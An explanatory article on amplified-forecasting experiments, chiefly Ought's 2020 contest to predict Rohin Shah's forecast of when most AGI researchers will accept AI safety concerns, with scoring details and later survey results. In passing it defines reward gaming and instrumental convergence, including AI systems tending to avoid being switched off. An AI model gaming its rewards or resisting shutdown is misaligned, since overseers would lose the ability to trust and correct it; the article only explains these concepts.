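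Models can also replace much of the forecasters' labour. At the 2019 pace of 30 minutes per claim, one person would need about 750 hours to forecast all 1,499 questions. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents research each question, then had a model give a probability in a single step. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 and OpenAI's GPT-5 had 0.149. A forecaster who gave every question a 29% probability, the overall rate of "yes" answers, would have scored about 0.21.

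On a sample of 500 questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when GPT-5 first researched and forecast three to five smaller questions related to each main one. Christiano's scheme includes a similar step, splitting questions into smaller ones, which the 2019 team left out.

A fact-checker could use only part of this. The system discarded almost nine in ten of its draft questions, which is fine for a test of forecasting skill. But someone checking Landes can't discard a claim because it is hard to word, since the book's argument may depend on it. The questions also concerned public events, such as whether a regulator would approve a drug by a certain date, and a model that predicts those well may not predict a particular researcher's opinion of a history book. Cheap AI research also strengthens the case for hiring researchers instead of forecasters, because if an agent can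 investigate a claim cheaply, Van Nostrand might rather read its findings than its prediction of what she would say.

### After the third round

For another round, Van Nostrand had started reading James Scott's *Against the Grain*, which is about early settlements, grain and the first states. It looked easier to check than Landes's book because Scott supports his broad claims with specific ones that she could look up. But the team was reworking the project, and researching the claims early would have spoiled them as forecasting questions, so she put her evaluation on hold.

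When users of LessWrong, a forum for the rationality community, later reviewed posts from 2019, some admired the experiment. The person who nominated it called it the most serious attempt they knew of to amplify someone's reasoning in this way, though "only a baby step". Another reviewer praised the method but hadn't found the results very surprising. Both hoped others would take the work further.

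The organisations behind it are now largely inactive. Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber started Parallel Forecast in 2018. QURI, the nonprofit founded in 2019 to support their projects and Gooen's, has since listed Parallel Forecast's budget as inactive. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen (2026) announced in June that Foretold had not worked for some time and that QURI would formally close it. QURI stopped developing new software and doing new research, and Gooen left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. He said work like QURI's had become harder to fund because most effective altruism funders now focused on other areas, such as technical AI safety and biological risk.

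## Ought's competition to forecast Rohin Shah, July 2020

In July 2020 Ought ran a smaller test of the same idea, with Rohin Shah as the evaluator. Shah first predicted when most leading researchers would accept the case for AI safety. People on LessWrong then tried to change his mind and to predict his final forecast. His forecast changed only a little, as the winner, Ethan Perez, had guessed.

### Ought, Elicit and Shah

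Ought wanted to automate open-ended reasoning, the kind people use on questions with no quick measure of success. Paul Christiano, whose ideas also inspired the 2019 experiment, gave Ought $900,000. Until the end of 2019, Ought studied whether people could judge an argument when each person saw only one step. Participants caught some bad arguments but often disagreed about which steps were valid.

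Ought then turned to forecasting and built Elicit, an online tool for turning beliefs into probability distributions. A user might enter a 20% chance of something happening before 2030 and a 50% chance before 2045, and Elicit would fit a curve to fill in the gaps, as Ought's *Introducing Elicit* explained to Metaculus users. Users could attach their reasoning and save a snapshot for others to see. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) set out a larger plan, in which Elicit would learn from its users' reasoning and gradually take over more of it. Elicit later became an AI research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers.

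Ought tried a more direct kind of delegation in the same weeks. In *Delegate a forecast* (2020), two Ought staff offered to spend up to an hour forecasting any question a reader sent in. One parent asked when their daughter's passport would arrive. The forecast had a median of 3 October, but the passport came on 7 August.

Shah was a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, and published the *Alignment Newsletter*. His question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can.

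### When will most AGI researchers agree?

Shah imagined talking about safety every year with 2,000 top AI researchers, the 1,000 best paid in industry and the 1,000 most cited in academia. He would find out what they believed without trying to teach them anything. For each person, he would answer yes or no to three questions:

1. Is this person's work related to AGI, including AGI safety?
2. Does this person broadly understand the safety community's main concerns?
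3. Does this person agree that at least one of those concerns is still unsolved, and that nobody should build superintelligent AGI until it is solved?

He would then divide the number of people with a yes to all three questions by the number with a yes to the first. The forecast was for when this fraction would reach one half. If it never did, the answer counted as "after 2100".

Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 work on something related to AGI, 500 of those understand the concerns, and 450 of the 500 agree. The fraction is 450/1,200, or 37.5%. People who have never thought about safety lower the fraction just as much as people who reject the arguments. One entrant mistakenly divided by the number who understood the concerns, which would give 90% in this example. After noticing the error, the entrant lowered their estimate of present agreement to between a quarter and a third.

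The second question was fairly demanding. In 2020, Shah would have looked for an understanding of reward gaming, instrumental convergence, and the difficulty of getting AI to learn what people value. Reward gaming is when an AI system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Shah would not have required an understanding of inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system adopts the goal its designers trained it on, because safety researchers had not agreed on how much it mattered.

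Shah cared about the answer because he thought any realistic plan for safe AI needed prestigious researchers to believe in the risk. A safer method may cost more or work less well, and a company will use it only if its decision-makers think it is necessary. The company's senior researchers shape that opinion, and governments probably defer to prestigious experts too. Shah was more interested in what would lead researchers to agree than in when they would.

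Some of the wording was still ambiguous. Shah said he would stay out of the discussion until the competition closed and told entrants to assume whatever they thought he would assume. A commenter asked what counts as building superintelligent AGI. If it includes early theoretical work, almost nobody in the field would agree to wait, but if it means finishing the last phase of training, well over half might already agree. Shah explained only afterwards that he had meant something like the last phase. Language researchers did count as AGI researchers, but entrants had to guess that too.

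### Shah's prior

Shah spent about 30 minutes on his prior. He gave only a 0.1% chance that the majority already existed.

Shah expected AI with roughly human-level reasoning in about 20 years. He thought a "warning shot", an event alarming enough to get researchers interested in safety, would probably come a few years before that. Agreement would then take another one to ten years to spread. The two adjustments roughly cancel out, so his median for agreement, if it came at all, was also about 20 years away.

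He gave a 25% chance that it would never happen: 10% for reaching superintelligence without a significant warning shot, and 15% for researchers not reacting enough or taking too long to agree. He added 10% for other delays, such as AGI arriving after 2100 or the safety community disappearing first, which brought "after 2100 or never" to 35%. He put about 35% on the next 20 years and 30% on the period from then until 2100, and adjusted a curve in Elicit until it fitted.

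### Two prizes

Ought offered two $200 prizes. One went to the forecast closest to Shah's posterior, the distribution he would draw after spending two to five hours on the comments and the question.

The other prize was for changing Shah's mind. He rated each comment from 0 to 5 by how much its reasoning had affected his thinking, and Ought drew the winner at random, with chances proportional to the ratings. If the ratings added up to 40, a comment rated 5 would have had a one-in-eight chance of winning, worth $25 on average. A comment rated 1 would have been worth $5, so even a modest contribution was worth posting. Ought was paying people to influence Shah, whereas the team in 2019 had tried to limit how much forecasters' opinions influenced Van Nostrand.

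Ought hoped that a mechanism like this would eventually save Shah time. In real use, he would work through the arguments and draw his own posterior for only one question in ten. For the other nine, he would skim the main arguments and adopt the predicted posterior as his view. Working through all ten himself would take 20 to 50 hours, at two to five hours each, so the saving could be large. The competition had only one question, and Shah was certain to answer it, so it didn't test whether people would still try hard when he probably wouldn't draw his own posterior.

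### What changed Shah's mind

In his posterior, Shah raised the chance that the majority already existed from 0.1% to 3%, and the chance of "after 2100 or never" from 35% to 40%. Ought called the new distribution a bit more optimistic and more uncertain. The optimism can only be about the near term, because the total chance of a majority by 2100 fell from 65% to 60%.

The change from 0.1% to 3% was partly a correction. One forecaster doubted that Shah knew enough to be so sure, and said that in their own tests, "I'd be very surprised if I were wrong" had meant about 95%. Shah remembered meaning to put 1%, but found 0.1% in his notes and couldn't explain it. He agreed that 0.1% was far too confident.

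Perez, who won the forecasting prize, also gave Shah an argument he hadn't considered. Perez argued that researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding them, often understood safety concerns because they had seen rewards go wrong. Researchers in language and computer vision, who were more numerous, mostly didn't understand these concerns. Among the 100 most cited researchers in language processing, Perez recognised only one who was probably sympathetic to them. Perez thought Shah should shift his whole forecast about five years later. Shah lowered his probability for the next five to ten years but wouldn't shift the rest, because he expected that it would become clearer over time which fields mattered for AGI and that safety researchers would aim their arguments at those fields.

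Another commenter gave a 50% chance that a global catastrophe, such as human extinction, would end the discussion of AI safety before a majority agreed. Shah thought 10% was closer, at least for catastrophes before AGI, but the comment still moved him towards "after 2100 or never" and probably explains some of the rise to 40%.

Two other new points had small effects. Prominent researchers have a reason to read about AI safety because journalists and others often ask them about it. Younger researchers also seemed more likely to be concerned.

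Many other commenters made sensible points that Shah had already taken into account. One argued that opinion could shift suddenly, as it had in early 2020 when offices closed because of Covid. Shah had already allowed for this when he assumed that concern would spread within a few years of a warning shot, so he learned only that someone else found it important. He explained that it was hard to know how much to change his forecast in response to an argument he had already considered, and that a number would have helped more. If a commenter who knows many AGI researchers puts 20% on the next five years, Shah can at least compare that with his own figure and ask why they differ.

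Surveys had little effect on him either. A commenter cited one in which 36% of 72 people at AGI workshops expected human-level AI to be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Shah replied that many people favour caution with any important technology without understanding the particular concerns. He also doubted that many of the respondents would be among his 2,000.

Another commenter suggested Laplace's rule, which gives an event that hasn't happened in n years a chance of m/(n + m + 1) of happening in the next m. If the count starts in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, the chance of a majority within 20 years is 20/85, or 24%. Shah pointed out that one could just as well start in 2014, when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* first made the case to AI researchers in earnest. The rule then gives 20/27, or 74%. Because the result depended so much on the starting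 year, the rule gave Shah little reason to move far from 35%.

Jacob Pfau won the comment prize in the weighted draw. Because the winner was drawn at random from the rated comments, the win doesn't show that Pfau's comment influenced Shah the most.

### How Perez won

Perez started from Shah's prior and assumed that Shah wouldn't move far from it. Perez then estimated the likely changes from how many comments pointed each way and how many votes they had. Perez multiplied the probability for 2020–2022 by four, raised 2023–2032 by 20% and 2033–2040 by 15%, and cut everything later by 10%. Elicit rescaled the result to add up to 100%.

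After rescaling, Perez's probability for "after 2100 or never" fell from 35% to about 31%. Shah raised it to 40%, so Perez had moved it in the wrong direction, but the other entrants had cut it even more. Perez personally thought the case for a later date was stronger, but forecast an earlier one for Shah because most of the other comments were optimistic.

Ought measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If Shah's posterior gives probability pᵢ to each bin and a forecast gives it qᵢ, the divergence is

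D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

D is zero when the two distributions match. If the true answer were drawn at random from Shah's posterior, the forecast's log score, the measure used in 2019, would be worse than the posterior's own by D on average. With natural logarithms, D is in nats.

As an illustration, divide the forecast into three bins: already true, true later but by 2100, and after 2100 or never. Shah's posterior was 3%, 57% and 40%. His unchanged prior was 0.1%, 64.9% and 35%, which gives

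0.03 ln(0.03/0.001) + 0.57 ln(0.57/0.649) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.35) ≈ 0.102 − 0.074 + 0.053 ≈ 0.08.

The table compares this with three other forecasts. Ought compared full curves, so these are not the entrants' actual scores.

| Already true | Later, by 2100 | After 2100 or never | KL divergence from Shah's posterior, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 64.9% | 35% | 0.081 |
| 1% | 64% | 35% | 0.020 |
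| 3% | 66% | 31% | 0.018 |
| 3% | 62% | 35% | 0.005 |

Most of the prior's error comes from the first bin, where 0.1% is a 30-fold underestimate of the 3% Shah now considered likely. Changing 0.1% to 1%, the figure Shah remembered intending, removes three-quarters of the divergence. The third row shows that a forecast could cut the last bin to 31%, as Perez did, and still do much better than the unchanged prior.

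Ought named a winner but gave no scores, so we can't tell how much Perez's forecast improved on the full prior. Choosing the best entry afterwards also makes the method look better than it would in real use. Shah would have no winning forecast to use for the nine questions in ten that he didn't check. He would need an average of the forecasts or a forecaster with a good record, and one round is too little evidence that either would be reliable.

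The single prize also encouraged odd tactics. One forecaster admitted to roughly maximizing their chance of first place rather than their expected accuracy. The bonus for the top three crowdworkers had created the same incentive in 2019. Another commenter noticed that forecasters had an advantage if they entered late, after reading everyone else's arguments, and placed a guess just to one side of a rival's. Ought replied that people could update their entries, which helped early entrants but still favored whoever updated last. Paying everyone according to their score would have removed most of the incentive for both tactics.

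### Buck Shlegeris's forecast of computing power

A similar attempt just before the competition produced no result. Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting* (2020) asked people to predict Buck Shlegeris's "informed prediction" of the computing power used in the largest machine-learning training run before 2030. Shlegeris had co-written the 2018 paper on iterated amplification. The question was open to forecasts from 30 June to 8 July, and 23 people took part. The crowd's median was 12.3 on the question's scale, with half of its probability between about 9 and 16.4.

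The question resolved as ambiguous, so there was no answer to score the forecasts against. It is unclear why it resolved that way or who ran the question, and nothing links it to Ought. Forecasts would also have no answer to be scored against if an evaluator never gave a final judgment, or gave one that didn't fit the question.

### What AI researchers think now

Nobody appears to have run Shah's test, so the competition could show how well people predicted his opinion, but not whether he was right that a majority was unlikely in 2020. Later surveys cover parts of the question, usually with different respondents.

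The closest evidence is a survey of 111 AI experts reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). 77% of them agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That is a weaker claim than saying superintelligent AGI should wait, but it suggests that many would be open to the idea.

Far fewer would pass the second part of the test. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. If passing required knowing the term at least a little, at most 37% could pass, short of a majority. But people can understand an idea without knowing its name, and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Shah and one of the commenters had expected lack of understanding to be a bigger obstacle to a majority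 than disagreement, and Field's results support them.

Field also gave participants a short passage to read, usually about the dangers of advanced technology, and found no clear effect on their views. This fits Shah's assumption that only a striking event or an exceptional paper would persuade most researchers, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test of it. Only about 10% of those invited took part, and the sample included graduate students, so it may differ quite a bit from Shah's 2,000 researchers.

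In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers that 4,260 researchers gave to a much larger survey in June and July 2024. Asked for the one thing that most worried them about AI, 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation were all more common answers. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. These figures don't measure the share who would pass Shah's third part, because someone who worries most about misinformation may still think that superintelligence should wait.

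Many well-known researchers have publicly endorsed a related view. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in May 2023 hundreds of researchers and industry leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton and Bengio would rank near the top by citations. But people chose whether to sign, so the signatures don't show what fraction of top researchers agree, and the statement didn't call for delaying superintelligence.

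These surveys are also getting old. In Field's sample, 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. By November 2026, according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), it was very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers were sure AI wouldn't manage soon. Some expected AI to surpass people at every cognitive task before long, yet seemed to live as before. Researchers are probably less likely now to ignore safety because they think AGI is far away, but they can expect AGI soon without agreeing that it should be delayed.
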